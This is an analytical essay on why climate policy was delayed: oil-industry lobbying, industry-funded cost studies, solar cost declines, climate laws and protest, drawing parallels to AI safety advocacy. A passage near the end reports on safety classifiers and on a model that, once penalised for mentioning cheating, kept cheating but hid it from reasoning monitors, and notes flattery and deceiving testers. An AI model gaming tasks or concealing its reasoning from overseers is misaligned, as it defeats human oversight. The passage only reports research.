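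The planners had some reason to expect this to work. They cited a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", in which 58 per cent became more likely to oppose Kyoto after hearing that some scientists doubted the evidence. But the plan is better evidence of intent than of effect. It was a draft that still needed funders, and the Congressional Record (1998) contains a speech attacking it in the House of Representatives on 27 April, only weeks after Walker sent it out. The planners also complained that industry had "ceded the science" and fought mainly on cost. That complaint understates the coalition's attacks on the IPCC, but it suggests that insiders did not think those attacks had worked.

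The arguments about cost rested largely on studies that the industry paid for. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta 2021) follows a group of economists, most of them at the consulting firm Charles River Associates, whom the API hired repeatedly from 1991. For their 1997 study of a climate treaty, the economists assumed a rate at which emissions would grow without the treaty, then subtracted the emissions it would allow to get the required cut. They assumed that people would achieve this cut mainly by using less energy. They then used a model of the world economy to estimate how much prices would have to rise for people to do so, and calculated the loss of output from that.

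The model included clean energy only as a ceiling on this price. The economists assumed that clean energy would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much if engineers made unexpected progress. They also left out every benefit of avoiding climate change. Paul Bernstein, one of the economists, told Franta that the models could compare the costs of different policies but could not show whether a policy was worth having. "I think it served the API's purpose," he said. Politicians and companies often cited the results without mentioning who had paid for them.

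Franta has been a consulting expert in climate litigation, and some of the faults he describes were common among economists at the time. Bernstein points out that other groups, including one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got similar results, though oil companies helped fund that group too. In 1998 the consultants put the cost of Kyoto at $100 billion a year, ten times the Clinton administration's figure, which was optimistic because it assumed that America could buy many of its cuts cheaply abroad. Solar power did cost several times as much as coal power in 1997, but the consultants' least defensible assumption was that its price would never fall.

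The industry also delayed policy by accepting that governments should act but disputing the order of steps. The coalition wanted voluntary measures before compulsory ones and an economic evaluation before either. In 1991 it claimed to have changed energy legislation so that officials would have to evaluate any climate measure thoroughly before adopting it. It also insisted that developing countries cut their emissions at the same time as rich ones. Developing countries would not agree, so this condition, though it sounded fair, worked as a veto.

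Voluntary measures delayed binding ones by years because governments had to see them fail before they could make the case for anything stronger. President Clinton's climate plan of October 1993 relied entirely on voluntary measures. Within a year his officials could see that these were inadequate, but the United States did not support a binding treaty until 1996. In 2002 President George W. Bush replaced Kyoto with another voluntary programme, which aimed only to slow the growth of emissions.

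Climate lobbying grew much larger after the coalition closed in 2002. *The climate lobby* (2018) counted just over $2 billion in federal lobbying on climate legislation between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel companies, utilities and transport companies spent about ten times as much as environmental groups and renewable energy companies. These totals come from disclosure reports, which leave out advertising and donations to think tanks. They also include spending by companies that wanted a climate law but hoped to shape it in their favour.

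### Whether lobbying changed American decisions

The industry's influence is easiest to see in Congress, where opponents of climate bills quoted the consultants for two decades. Franta collected their speeches.

| Measure | Cost claim that opponents cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy tax, 1993 | Nearly 400,000 jobs lost by 1998 | Passed the House 219–213 in a budget bill, dropped in the Senate |
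| Resolution against a Kyoto-style treaty, 1997 | Growth 1 per cent a year lower | Passed the Senate 95–0 |
| Cap on emissions, 2003 | Up to 610,000 jobs lost by 2020 | Lost in the Senate 43–55 |
| Second version, 2005 | 1.3 million jobs lost in 2020 | Lost in the Senate 38–60 |
| Cap on emissions, 2008 | $800–1,300 per household by 2015 | 48 Senate votes to proceed, 60 needed |
| Cap on emissions, 2009 | At least 2.3 million fewer jobs each year | Passed the House 219–212, never reached a Senate vote |

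The speeches prove that opponents used the studies, but not that the studies won any votes. A senator from a coal state had reason to oppose a carbon price with or without a consultant's report. The speech against the 2003 bill that Franta quotes was given in 2004, after the vote.

The defeat of the 1993 energy tax is the best evidence for the industry's influence. The American Energy Alliance, an industry group, spent millions of dollars on a campaign that threatened Democratic senators in swing states with defeat. David Boren, a Democrat from oil-producing Oklahoma, held the deciding vote on the Senate Finance Committee and opposed the tax, and senators replaced it with a small rise in petrol duty. Because the outcome depended on one vote, either a modest campaign or the wishes of Oklahoma's voters could have been enough to defeat the tax.

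By contrast, lobbyists probably did not decide the 1997 resolution. Nobody voted against it, so it would have passed without lobbying even if lobbyists had changed dozens of votes. Their part in President Bush's rejection of Kyoto in 2001 is harder to judge. Officials preparing to meet the coalition that June planned to tell its members that he had rejected the treaty partly "based on input from you". But this was a compliment to political allies, and the Senate would not have ratified the treaty anyway. Brulle also quotes the coalition's public relations firm taking credit for turning press coverage around, but the quotation comes from the firm's promotional material.

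The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode made a more careful estimate for the 2009 bill in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019). They used share prices to work out how much each company stood to gain or lose, and combined this with what it spent on lobbying. They concluded that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent. The result depends on their model of how companies decide what to spend, but it is consistent with a closely divided Congress. If it is right, lobbying was an important cause of the defeat, though the bill might well have failed without it.

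The defeats added less to emissions than campaigners often suppose, at least at first. If the United States had joined Kyoto and met its target at home, it would have emitted about 5 billion tonnes less between 2008 and 2012, about as much as the world now emits in six weeks. It could instead have met the target by buying Russia's spare allowances, which would have done little to reduce emissions. The 2009 bill would have cut American emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020. Without it, they were about 13 per cent below that level in 2019, largely because cheap gas and wind power had displaced coal. The bill's defeat made a larger difference later, because the bill would have required a 42 per cent cut by 2030, which the country is far from achieving.

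These calculations leave out America's influence on other countries. A carbon price in the largest economy might have made clean technology cheap sooner and given China and India one less excuse to wait. This could be the industry's most important effect, but nobody has measured it.

### Reasons for delay that do not involve lobbying

Governments would have had a reason to limit their emissions cuts even if no company had lobbied them. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, and one country suffers a tenth of it. That country gains $10 by avoiding the tonne, so acting alone it will make only the cuts that cost less than $10 a tonne, although the world would benefit from any cut costing less than $100. Economists call this free-riding, because each country hopes to benefit from cuts that others pay for.

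Free-riding explains why treaties are weak, but it explains national policy less well. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that governments seldom wait to see what other countries do. They argued that climate policy depends mainly on whether the domestic groups that gain from it are stronger than those that lose. On that view, the industry's influence is central to explaining the delay.

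Most of the growth in emissions happened outside the United States, so American lobbying cannot account for most of it. *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reviews why yearly emissions rose by 60 per cent between 1990 and 2018. Over that period, developing countries produced nearly half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, while emitting about 3 tonnes per person a year, compared with 11 in rich countries. Hundreds of millions of people were getting electricity, steel and transport for the first time, and coal was usually the cheapest way to supply them.

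Governments also had few affordable alternatives to fossil fuels before about 2010, while solar power was still expensive. France showed in the 1980s that a country could replace most of its fossil-fuelled electricity with nuclear power, but this required a wealthy state with a strong engineering industry. A government that wanted to act in 1995 could have saved energy, burned gas instead of coal or built reactors.

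If fossil-fuel producers were the main obstacle, countries that produce little fossil fuel should have acted faster, but this rough test gives mixed results. Japan imports nearly all its fuel, yet it emitted about a tenth more carbon dioxide in 2007 than in 1990, and it later declined to take on a target for the Kyoto Protocol's second period. Sweden, which has almost no oil or coal, introduced a carbon tax in 1991, but so did Norway, a large oil exporter. Britain had North Sea oil and BP's headquarters when Parliament passed a binding climate law almost unanimously in 2008, and it has since cut its emissions to about half their 1990 level.

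Japan's record partly reflects the industries that burn fossil fuel. Its utilities, steelmakers and car companies had as much to lose from emission limits as their American counterparts, which made up much of the Global Climate Coalition's membership. In other countries, the state produces the fuel. The governments of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia have obstructed climate talks, and a ban on company lobbyists would not have kept them out.

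Stoddard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They consider the industry a serious obstacle, and blame its lobbying for keeping the United States and Australia among the laggards. But they find that vested interests extend "well beyond the usual suspects", to governments, armed forces and wealthy consumers. They identify power as the factor common to nine separate explanations. This emphasis partly reflects their preference for contributors known for challenging orthodox views. Their evidence that no single industry explains the delay is more persuasive than their choice of power as the common cause.

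The industry probably delayed binding American climate policy by several years, and perhaps by more than a decade if the 1993 tax or the 2009 bill would otherwise have become law. Its opposition explains much less of the growth in world emissions, because campaigners who had beaten the industry in Washington would still have faced rising energy demand in Asia and expensive alternatives to coal.

### Oil companies in court

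Courts may produce better evidence of what the companies did. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018 over the local costs of climate change. Colorado's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the ruling.

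Drugmand (2026) reported in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was open. Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself, and if the other eight divide evenly, Colorado's decision will stand. The Court normally decides the cases it has heard by early July, so a ruling should come by mid-2027. Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to protect the companies from such suits.

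A win would only allow Boulder to continue towards a trial, more than eight years after it sued. But a trial would require the companies to hand over documents, which Brulle considers critical for filling gaps in the industry's history. Boulder would have to connect the companies' conduct to damage in one county, but would not have to prove that the industry delayed the world's climate policy.

European courts have gone further on some points. In May 2025 a German appeal court rejected a Peruvian farmer's lawsuit against the power company RWE because the flood risk to his house was too low, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable. That October a Paris court found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers with claims about becoming carbon neutral. Neither ruling requires a company to produce less oil or burn less coal.

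### AI companies that warn and lobby

Exxon's scientists gave their warnings mostly to managers and other scientists, while its executives expressed doubt in public. The heads of several AI companies warn the public themselves, but money from their industry also funds a campaign against regulation. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a network of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections. Its first backers included Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It raised more than $100 million, nearly five times the combined spending of the Global Climate Coalition and its $13 million advertising campaign against Kyoto, and more than twice as much after inflation.

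Leading the Future wants one national framework to replace a patchwork of state laws, which it says would slow American companies and help China. Allies of the Global Climate Coalition attacked the Kyoto Protocol with a similar slogan, "It's not global and it won't work." The argument has some merit in both cases, since rules that bind only one country can move the activity abroad. But the Global Climate Coalition also used it to demand a condition it knew other countries would refuse. Legislators can check whether an AI company that asks for national or international rules supports any specific version of them.

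AI safety advocates have an ally in industry that the climate movement lacked in the 1990s. BP left the Global Climate Coalition but did not fund a campaign to elect supporters of emission limits, whereas Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Hashim and Irwin reported that pro-safety committees gained ground during the midterm campaign while Leading the Future had setbacks. Money from one part of the industry can therefore offset money from another, as long as the companies disagree.

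The number of winning candidates is a poor measure of what this spending achieves, because committees tend to back people who are likely to win anyway. The American Energy Alliance got its result in 1993 by making sitting senators afraid of losing. A similar effect would appear in how legislators vote on AI bills after seeing a colleague attacked, and it could occur even if the attack failed.

The companies' warnings can be read as sincere, because they invite regulation, alarm customers and help critics, all of which businesses usually try to avoid. Anthropic's donation also helps candidates who may restrict its products. A more cynical reading is that a company that calls its technology dangerous is also advertising how powerful the technology is. Strict rules can suit a large company, which can afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals. Talk of danger may also win officials'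 trust, and with it a say in writing the rules.

Both motives can exist in one company, and more easily in one industry. OpenAI's chief executive has committed to slowing down while a co-founder funds opponents of regulation, though a co-founder's donation is not company policy. Oil companies have taken both positions for years. Stoddard and colleagues cite research showing that they lobbied to weaken climate policies while claiming to support the Paris Agreement.

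A company's conduct is better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. A sincere company should support binding rules that would hurt its business, and should keep supporting them when a bill is close to passing. A company that is positioning itself will prefer voluntary commitments, or thresholds that it already meets. Internal documents would be better evidence still, but journalists uncovered Exxon's only in 2015, 38 years after the earliest forecast that Supran and colleagues tested. If AI able to do most human intellectual work is only a few years away, legislators cannot wait that long. They could instead require AI companies to disclose their internal risk assessments now, whatever the companies' motives are.

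## How far advocacy produced cheap clean energy and climate laws

By about 2018, developers could sell unsubsidised solar power for less than fossil-fuelled power. Campaigners count this fall in price among their greatest successes, and Newman's case for patience depends largely on it. If campaigning made clean energy cheap, AI safety advocates can hope to do something similar for safe AI, but the precedent is weaker if engineers and industrial planners lowered the price for their own reasons.

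### How a learning curve works

A technology's learning rate is the percentage by which its cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production means everything ever made, not one year's output. If production has doubled *n* times, then:

*Cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ*

Since the 1970s, the cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, ten doublings cut the cost by about 89 per cent (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107) but multiply cumulative production by 1,024. Later doublings therefore require a world market, while a modest subsidy can be enough for the early ones because they involve far fewer panels.

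*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that the inflation-adjusted cost of a solar panel fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012. At a 20 per cent learning rate, a fall of that size takes nearly 15 doublings of cumulative production.

The curve shows only a correlation, though. Building more panels may make them cheaper, but cheaper panels also sell better, and a breakthrough in a university laboratory could produce the same curve. To find out what subsidies contributed, researchers have to look at what went into the panel.

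### What lowered the cost of a panel

Kavlak and colleagues started from an equation for the cost of a panel. Simplified, it reads:

*Cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per panel × share of panels without faults)*

Nearly everything in this equation improved at once, and the improvements multiplied one another, so changing one item at a time and adding up the savings would give the wrong total. The researchers instead weighted each change by the typical size of the costs it affected. For efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, the calculation is:

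*Saving = typical cost over the period × ln(new efficiency ÷ old efficiency)*

Efficiency rose from 8 per cent in 1980 to 13 per cent in 2001. The logarithm of the ratio between those two figures is 0.49. Multiplying this by the typical cost, about $12.30 per watt, gives the saving from better efficiency, which was about $6 of the $25 fall in cost.

| Change | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
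|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon in each panel | 15% | 8% |
| Larger silicon wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer faulty panels | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% |

Kavlak and colleagues then sorted these changes by their deeper causes. Over the whole period, research and development accounted for 59 per cent of the fall, economies of scale for 22 per cent, and routine improvements on the production line for 7 per cent. Most of the rest came from silicon, which the computer chip industry had made cheaper.

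They attribute about 60 per cent of the fall to policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar power. This figure includes the effects of economies of scale, production-line improvements and half of the research, because companies paid for roughly half of the research. If company research had achieved nothing, which is unlikely, the share would drop to about a third.

The 60 per cent figure is probably too high, because it assumes that companies did research and built factories only in response to policy. Some would have made panels anyway for satellites, pocket calculators and remote telephone stations. The figure also includes the effect of subsidies that governments introduced without pressure from campaigners, so the movement's own share must be smaller.

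The timing limits that share further, because almost nine tenths of the fall in dollars came before 2001, when Germany's subsidy, the most famous one, had barely begun. The later fall was only $3 per watt, but it cut the remaining cost by nearly three quarters and brought the cost of solar power close to that of coal power.

### From German protests to Chinese factories

Greg Nemet, who wrote a history of solar power, says in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap* that the United States created the technology, Germany built a market, and China made it cheap. Campaigners have their best claim to credit in Germany, whose part of the story began with nuclear power.

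In the mid-1970s West Germany was expanding nuclear power quickly, which led to bitter confrontations with opponents. Members of local and environmental groups later founded the Green party with left-wing students (Bruns 2011). *The politics and policy of energy system transformation*, by Jacobsson and the political scientist Volkmar Lauber, traces the effect on policy. In 1980 a parliamentary commission recommended giving priority to energy saving and renewables. Research spending on renewables rose from 20 million marks in 1974 to 300 million in 1982, then fell by almost half under a conservative government. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 stopped further cuts. A 1990 law required utilities to buy renewable power at a set price, which was high enough for wind but far too low for solar.

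The German Greens entered the national government for the first time in 1998, as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. Their supporters had already tested higher payments for solar power in several cities, so a draft law was ready. Hans-Josef Fell of the Greens and Hermann Scheer of the Social Democrats got it through parliament as the Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000.

The German act guaranteed anyone who installed solar panels a fixed 20 years of payments for their electricity, at a price well above the market rate. People who installed panels later got a lower price, which rewarded early buyers and allowed for the expected fall in costs. Germany copied the declining subsidy from Japan and the long contract from California. Because the income was almost free of risk, banks lent for panels at around 2 per cent interest, and the German solar market quadrupled in the first year.

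Two things helped the law survive. Heavy industry was largely exempt from paying for it, so manufacturers had less reason to fight it. Households paid through their electricity bills, which was hard on poorer families. Utilities had strong reason to oppose the law, since solar power would undercut their coal and gas plants on sunny days, but German politicians told Nemet that the companies never believed solar would grow large enough to matter.

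Parliament raised the payments in 2004, and demand for solar panels exceeded what German factories could supply. An engineer trained at a leading Australian solar laboratory had founded Suntech in Wuxi, near Shanghai, with about $5 million. Its first production line could equip only a few thousand houses a year. German buyers distrusted Chinese panels until they learned that Suntech's team had worked on record-breaking solar cells. Suntech and its rivals then raised hundreds of millions of dollars on the New York Stock Exchange, bought machinery in Europe and the United States, and sold panels to Germany and later to Spain and California.

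The cost data fit this history well. Between 2001 and 2012, a typical factory's annual output capacity grew from 13 to 1,000 megawatts of panels, and larger factories became the main reason for falling costs. By 2024 Chinese companies were selling panels for about 10 cents per watt.

Nemet thinks that without the German law, Spain, California or China might have built the first big market, but later. He also counts about 35 years in which governments did little with solar power, including the 15 years after President Reagan's government cut American solar research by 90 per cent. He thinks a steadier effort could have saved about half of that time, and China might then have industrialised with much less coal. This thought experiment may be too optimistic. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that up to 23 per cent of the fall in cost came from progress in other industries, chiefly computer chips,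 which solar campaigners could not have sped up.

Climate was also not the main concern of German activists, many of whom wanted to escape nuclear power and the large utilities. Scheer called solar power an "emancipatory" technology. Leicht warns that neighbouring causes will take over an AI safety movement, but in Germany the votes for one of the most useful climate policies ever passed came from a neighbouring cause. The alliance also had a downside, because it led Germany to close its reactors before its coal plants.

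### The case for oil shocks and industrial policy

A rival account gives most of the credit to governments that feared for their energy supplies or wanted new industries. Arab oil producers cut off oil supplies to the United States, Japan and others in 1973, and MacroPolo (2021), a research group that studied China's economy, traces the solar programmes of the United States, Japan and Germany to that shock. These programmes did not depend on climate campaigners. Solar received less than 1 per cent of the money in the American energy programme that followed, but that was enough to transform a field of a few dozen people, and many of them stayed after the funding collapsed. Japan kept up its research through the 1980s, put tiny panels on watches and calculators, and in the mid-1990s began paying half the cost of rooftop systems, for which about 200,000 households signed up.

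The same is true of the Chinese factories. Nahm (2023) argues that provinces and cities built the industry by investing in manufacturing for export, and later by arranging cheap loans from state-owned banks. Nemet gives more credit to entrepreneurs who scrambled for money and second-hand machines. Both agree that the central government did not plan the industry at the start.

In *Comparing electricity transitions*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues also challenge the German part of the story. They compare Germany with Japan, another rich industrial country that had little oil or gas and built reactors after 1973. From the 1990s Germany turned to wind and solar power while Japan built more reactors. They argue that public opinion doesn't explain the difference, since Japanese protesters had blocked more than half of their country's planned reactors, and in a 2009 poll 65 per cent of Japanese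 called global warming a very serious problem, against 60 per cent of Germans. They point to Japan's faster-growing demand for electricity and greater dependence on imported fuel, and to the fact that in Germany onshore wind power spread easily and the nuclear industry was already stagnating.

This is good evidence that public concern alone does not change energy policy, but weaker evidence that organised advocacy doesn't, because voters who share an opinion can have very different amounts of power. German activists had a party in government and allies in parliament with a bill ready, while Japan's dominant party was close to the nuclear industry. Jacobsson finds that the German parliament repeatedly backed renewables against reluctant ministers. Energy security does not explain why Germany, which is rich in coal, paid so much for solar power.

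There is therefore a strong case that advocacy produced the German law, but a weak one that it produced the earlier research or the later factories. The law still mattered a great deal, because Suntech and its rivals grew by exporting and Germany was their first large market.

Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the increase in global emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise bring. Half of the emissions they avoid are in China, according to the Global Carbon Project, and independent campaigners there have little say over energy policy. The movement's largest practical success may therefore have come from creating a product that governments and companies wanted for their own reasons.

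### What national climate laws achieved

Campaigners also press for laws that cut emissions directly, and sometimes their part is easy to see. Friends of the Earth drafted a British climate bill in 2005, and 412 of the 646 members of Parliament signed a motion supporting it. Parliament passed a binding law in 2008. Most research on climate laws measures only their effects, so it doesn't show how much campaigners contributed to passing them.

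Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, studied 1,092 laws and government orders in 133 countries between 1999 and 2016. They compared the number of laws in each country with its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output, and allowed for income, weather, the business cycle and trends common to all countries. An additional law lowered emissions per unit of output by 0.78 per cent in its first three years and by 1.79 per cent after that. They could then estimate what a country would have emitted without its laws:

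*Emissions without laws = actual emissions × e^(0.0078 × recent laws + 0.0179 × older laws)*

A country with two recent climate laws and eight older ones would have emitted about 17 per cent more without them. Worldwide, climate laws avoided 38 billion tonnes of emissions over the 18 years. That is roughly one year's emissions, and more than ten times the highest estimate of what the Kyoto Protocol avoided. The reduction offset only about a third of the growth in emissions since 1999.

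Each act of parliament on climate change lowered emissions per unit of output by about 2.5 per cent in the long run, while executive orders had no significant effect. Implementation also mattered, since the long-run effect of a law was about nine times as large in countries with the strongest rule of law as in those with the weakest.

The method counts an appliance label and a national carbon tax as one law each. It may overestimate the effect of laws, because a government that becomes greener may both pass more laws and cut emissions by other means. It also misses some of their effect, because it removes trends common to all countries. For example, it doesn't count the German law's role in making solar panels cheaper in India.

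Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, searched 41 countries for sudden drops in emissions from buildings, electricity, industry or transport, compared with similar countries. They found 69 drops, averaging 19 per cent. They then checked a database of about 1,500 policies and found that, for 63 of the drops, the government had adopted or tightened at least one policy within two years of the drop.

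The number of the 1,500 policies that worked could be higher or lower than 63. The method cannot detect an effect smaller than about 4.5 to 13 per cent, so it misses policies that cut emissions gradually. Some of the 63 matches between a policy and a drop in emissions may also be coincidences. The database contains about nine policies for each sector of each country over 25 years, or nearly two every five years, so many drops would have had a policy close to them in time by chance.

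Seventy per cent of the drops in emissions that were matched to policies followed two or more of them. Emissions from British power stations fell sharply in 2015 and 2016. The government had set a minimum carbon price in 2013, but it had also subsidised renewables, tightened pollution standards and announced the end of coal power. Bans and subsidies usually had larger effects when governments combined them with a tax or another price on energy, whereas taxes often worked alone. Taxes worked less reliably in poorer countries, partly because the prices were too low, as the OECD's *What works* (2025) notes.

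The 63 successes avoided between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes in total, a small fraction of the 38 billion that Eskander and Fankhauser credit to all laws. Both figures could be right if most laws work slowly, but otherwise the larger one is too high. Even if all 41 countries matched the average drop in every sector before 2030, they would close only 26 per cent of the gap the UN expects between the world's emissions in that year and a path consistent with the Paris Agreement.

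### The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial repeal

President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, after the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. The law paid people and companies to build or buy clean technology and did little to penalise fossil fuels. Supporters expected this approach to protect the law, because factories and wind farms would create jobs, many of them in Republican districts, and the people who held those jobs would support keeping it.

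The plan partly worked. Most of the new factory investment went to Republican districts, and in August 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits. In July 2025, however, Congress cut them to help pay for President Trump's tax law. The Senate again divided 50–50, and only two House Republicans voted against the final bill.

| Tax credit | After the 2025 law |
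|---|---|
| Electric cars, up to $7,500 | Ended in September 2025 |
| Household solar panels, 30 per cent of the cost | Ended in December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Only for projects begun by 4 July 2026 or running by the end of 2027 |
| Batteries, nuclear and geothermal power | Continue into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese involvement |

The REPEAT Project, a Princeton-led team of energy modellers, estimated that the cuts would add about 470 million tonnes a year to American greenhouse gas emissions by 2035, more than Britain emits. The new constituency may have saved the credits for batteries and nuclear power, though some Republicans already supported these. It could not save the credits for electric cars, solar and wind, which Trump had campaigned against.

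Other countries have reversed climate laws too. In 2012 Canada repealed the law that implemented the Kyoto Protocol, and in 2014 Australia repealed its carbon price. Germany protected its solar subsidy better by guaranteeing each panel owner's rate for 20 years, so a later parliament could cut the rate only for new owners. The fall in the price of solar panels has lasted longest, because Congress can stop subsidizing their purchase but cannot return manufacturing costs to their 2000 level.

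### Whether safe AI can become cheap

The AI counterpart of a cheap solar panel would be a safety method that costs so little, or improves a product so much, that developers adopt it voluntarily. Researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system safe the "alignment tax". Newman doubted that safe AI would ever gain a price advantage.

One early method worked better than he had expected from the field. In 2022 OpenAI trained a language model on human ratings of its answers, and the training made it follow instructions more faithfully. Users preferred it to an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. Developers adopted the method quickly because it helped sell products.

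The cost of one AI safeguard has also fallen fast. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that watch a conversation for attempts to get help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They made the model about 24 per cent more expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a redesign that reduced this to about 1 per cent. A check on the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a filter that takes more. If costs fell 20 per cent with each doubling of production, a fall of that size would take about 14 doublings, but the redesign achieved it in a year. OpenAI put comparable filters on its ChatGPT agent in 2025, so more than one company has accepted the cost.

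Software also spreads more easily than hardware. Companies that wanted cheap solar panels had to wait for someone to build factories, but AI developers can copy a published safety technique at almost no cost.

But these filters stop people from misusing a model, and many AI safety advocates worry more about a model that escapes human control. One of the cheapest protections against that is to read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever it wrote about cheating on a task. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Developers who want readable reasoning must therefore give up some ways of training their models. Researchers from several companies also warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that future models may not reason in words. A safety method can stop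 working on the next model and leave researchers to start again, whereas a solar panel keeps working when someone invents a better power station.

Making AI safeguards cheap may not be enough to get them adopted. Many safeguards are less like clean energy than like scrubbers, the devices that remove sulphur dioxide from a power station's smoke. Scrubbers became cheaper and better after governments required them, but power companies seldom install one unless a rule or a price on pollution makes them, because most of the benefit goes to people downwind. An AI developer that prevents a catastrophe likewise receives only a small part of the benefit.

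Customers sometimes reward bad behavior in a model. In April 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT partly in response to users' ratings, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. The flattery was embarrassing and easy to notice, but customers would be much less likely to notice that a model had learned to deceive its testers.

The evidence supports some optimism about filters against misuse, which are cheap, already in use, and help companies avoid scandal. But nobody has yet shown a method of preventing loss of control that is both cheap and reliable on more capable models.

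Advocates could still try to copy what worked for solar. Kavlak and colleagues give research the largest share of the credit, and Nemet's history suggests that small sums can achieve a lot in a small field. The British government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025. Germany created demand for solar power by law, and governments could create demand for safety by buying AI only from developers that meet a safety standard. The German law was simple to run because a meter recorded every unit of solar electricity. A government that paid for safety would need a test that developers could not learn to pass without making their models safer.

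Even a free safeguard would leave one gap, because some companies release models that anyone can download and run, and a user who wants help with a weapon can leave the filter off.

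## Whether protest speeds policy up or divides the public

German campaigners had a party in government when they won their solar law. Most climate campaigners have to pressure politicians from outside government, and since 2018 many have relied on protest. PauseAI hopes to build similar pressure, while Leicht expects a public movement to damage its own cause. Researchers have studied enough climate protests to test both views, though they know far more about how protests affect attention and opinion than about how they affect laws and emissions.

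### What fifty studies measured

Laura Thomas-Walters and three colleagues at Yale University reviewed 50 studies in *The Impacts of Climate Activism* (2025). They found strong evidence that protest shifts public opinion and media coverage in the movement's favour. They found moderate evidence that it affects votes, what politicians talk about and the share prices of polluting companies, but only suggestive evidence that it affects policy and emissions, the outcomes campaigners most want to change. Nearly all the studies come from Western Europe and the United States, and few check whether an effect lasts.

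The effects of protest are mostly small. In a German panel survey, concern about climate change rose by about 1.2 percentage points after protests, according to a summary by Commons Library, a website for campaigners. The same summary covers Insulate Britain, a group that blocked motorways in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. Researchers estimated a 10 per cent chance that the group brought forward a government insulation scheme by about a year, an expected gain of five weeks.

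Grist reports that Thomas-Walters is also an activist with Extinction Rebellion. That is a reason to check the review's grades, though other people did most of the 50 studies. A larger worry is that journals prefer positive results. A reader of an earlier protest review by Social Change Lab pointed out that 1,000 studies of a useless tactic would produce about 50 significant findings by chance. Social Change Lab replied that it had looked at the share of studies with positive results, which was four out of five for voting, but accepted that some publication bias was likely. It had also deliberately chosen unusually influential movements, and it thinks most protest movements achieve little.

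### School strikes and the Green vote

German pupils and their supporters held nearly 4,000 climate protests in 2019. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, examined whether adults voted differently in places where more young people took part. Head counts were patchy and many pupils travelled to protests in other towns, so the researchers estimated turnout from mobile phone records:

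*A county's participation = sum over all protests of (journeys from the county to the place of the protest − usual journeys)*

They then compared participation with the change in the Green party's vote between the last election before the strikes and the next one of the same type. The Greens gained an extra 0.76 percentage points where participation was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between counties. The party's average had been 15.4 per cent, so this increased its vote by about a twentieth. (The paper gives the relative gain as 0.5 per cent, apparently a decimal slip.) Turnout hardly changed, so the Greens must have won these votes from other parties.

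Counties that were already turning green might have produced both more protesters and more Green voters. Fabel and colleagues therefore used the weather on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike. Rain kept some people at home, and people who missed the first strike were less likely to join later ones. If rain on that day affected later elections only by reducing protest, any difference in the vote between wet and dry counties must come from the protests. This method gave a smaller estimated gain of 0.43 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.85, which only just excludes zero. A simpler version gave a larger estimate that was not statistically significant.

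A survey of voting intentions is better evidence that the protests had an effect. Where participation was higher, more people planned to switch to the Greens, but only among those living with children under 18. A general trend towards the Greens in a county should have also appeared among people without children at home, so pupils probably persuaded their parents, though the data cannot show this directly.

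Comparing counties also misses any effect the strikes had on the whole country. The share of Germans who named the environment as one of the most pressing problems rose from about 10 per cent to almost 60 per cent during 2019, after years at around 4 per cent. The strikes may have caused much of that rise, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The Greens entered the national government in 2021 with 14.8 per cent of the vote and left it in 2025 after falling to 11.6 per cent.

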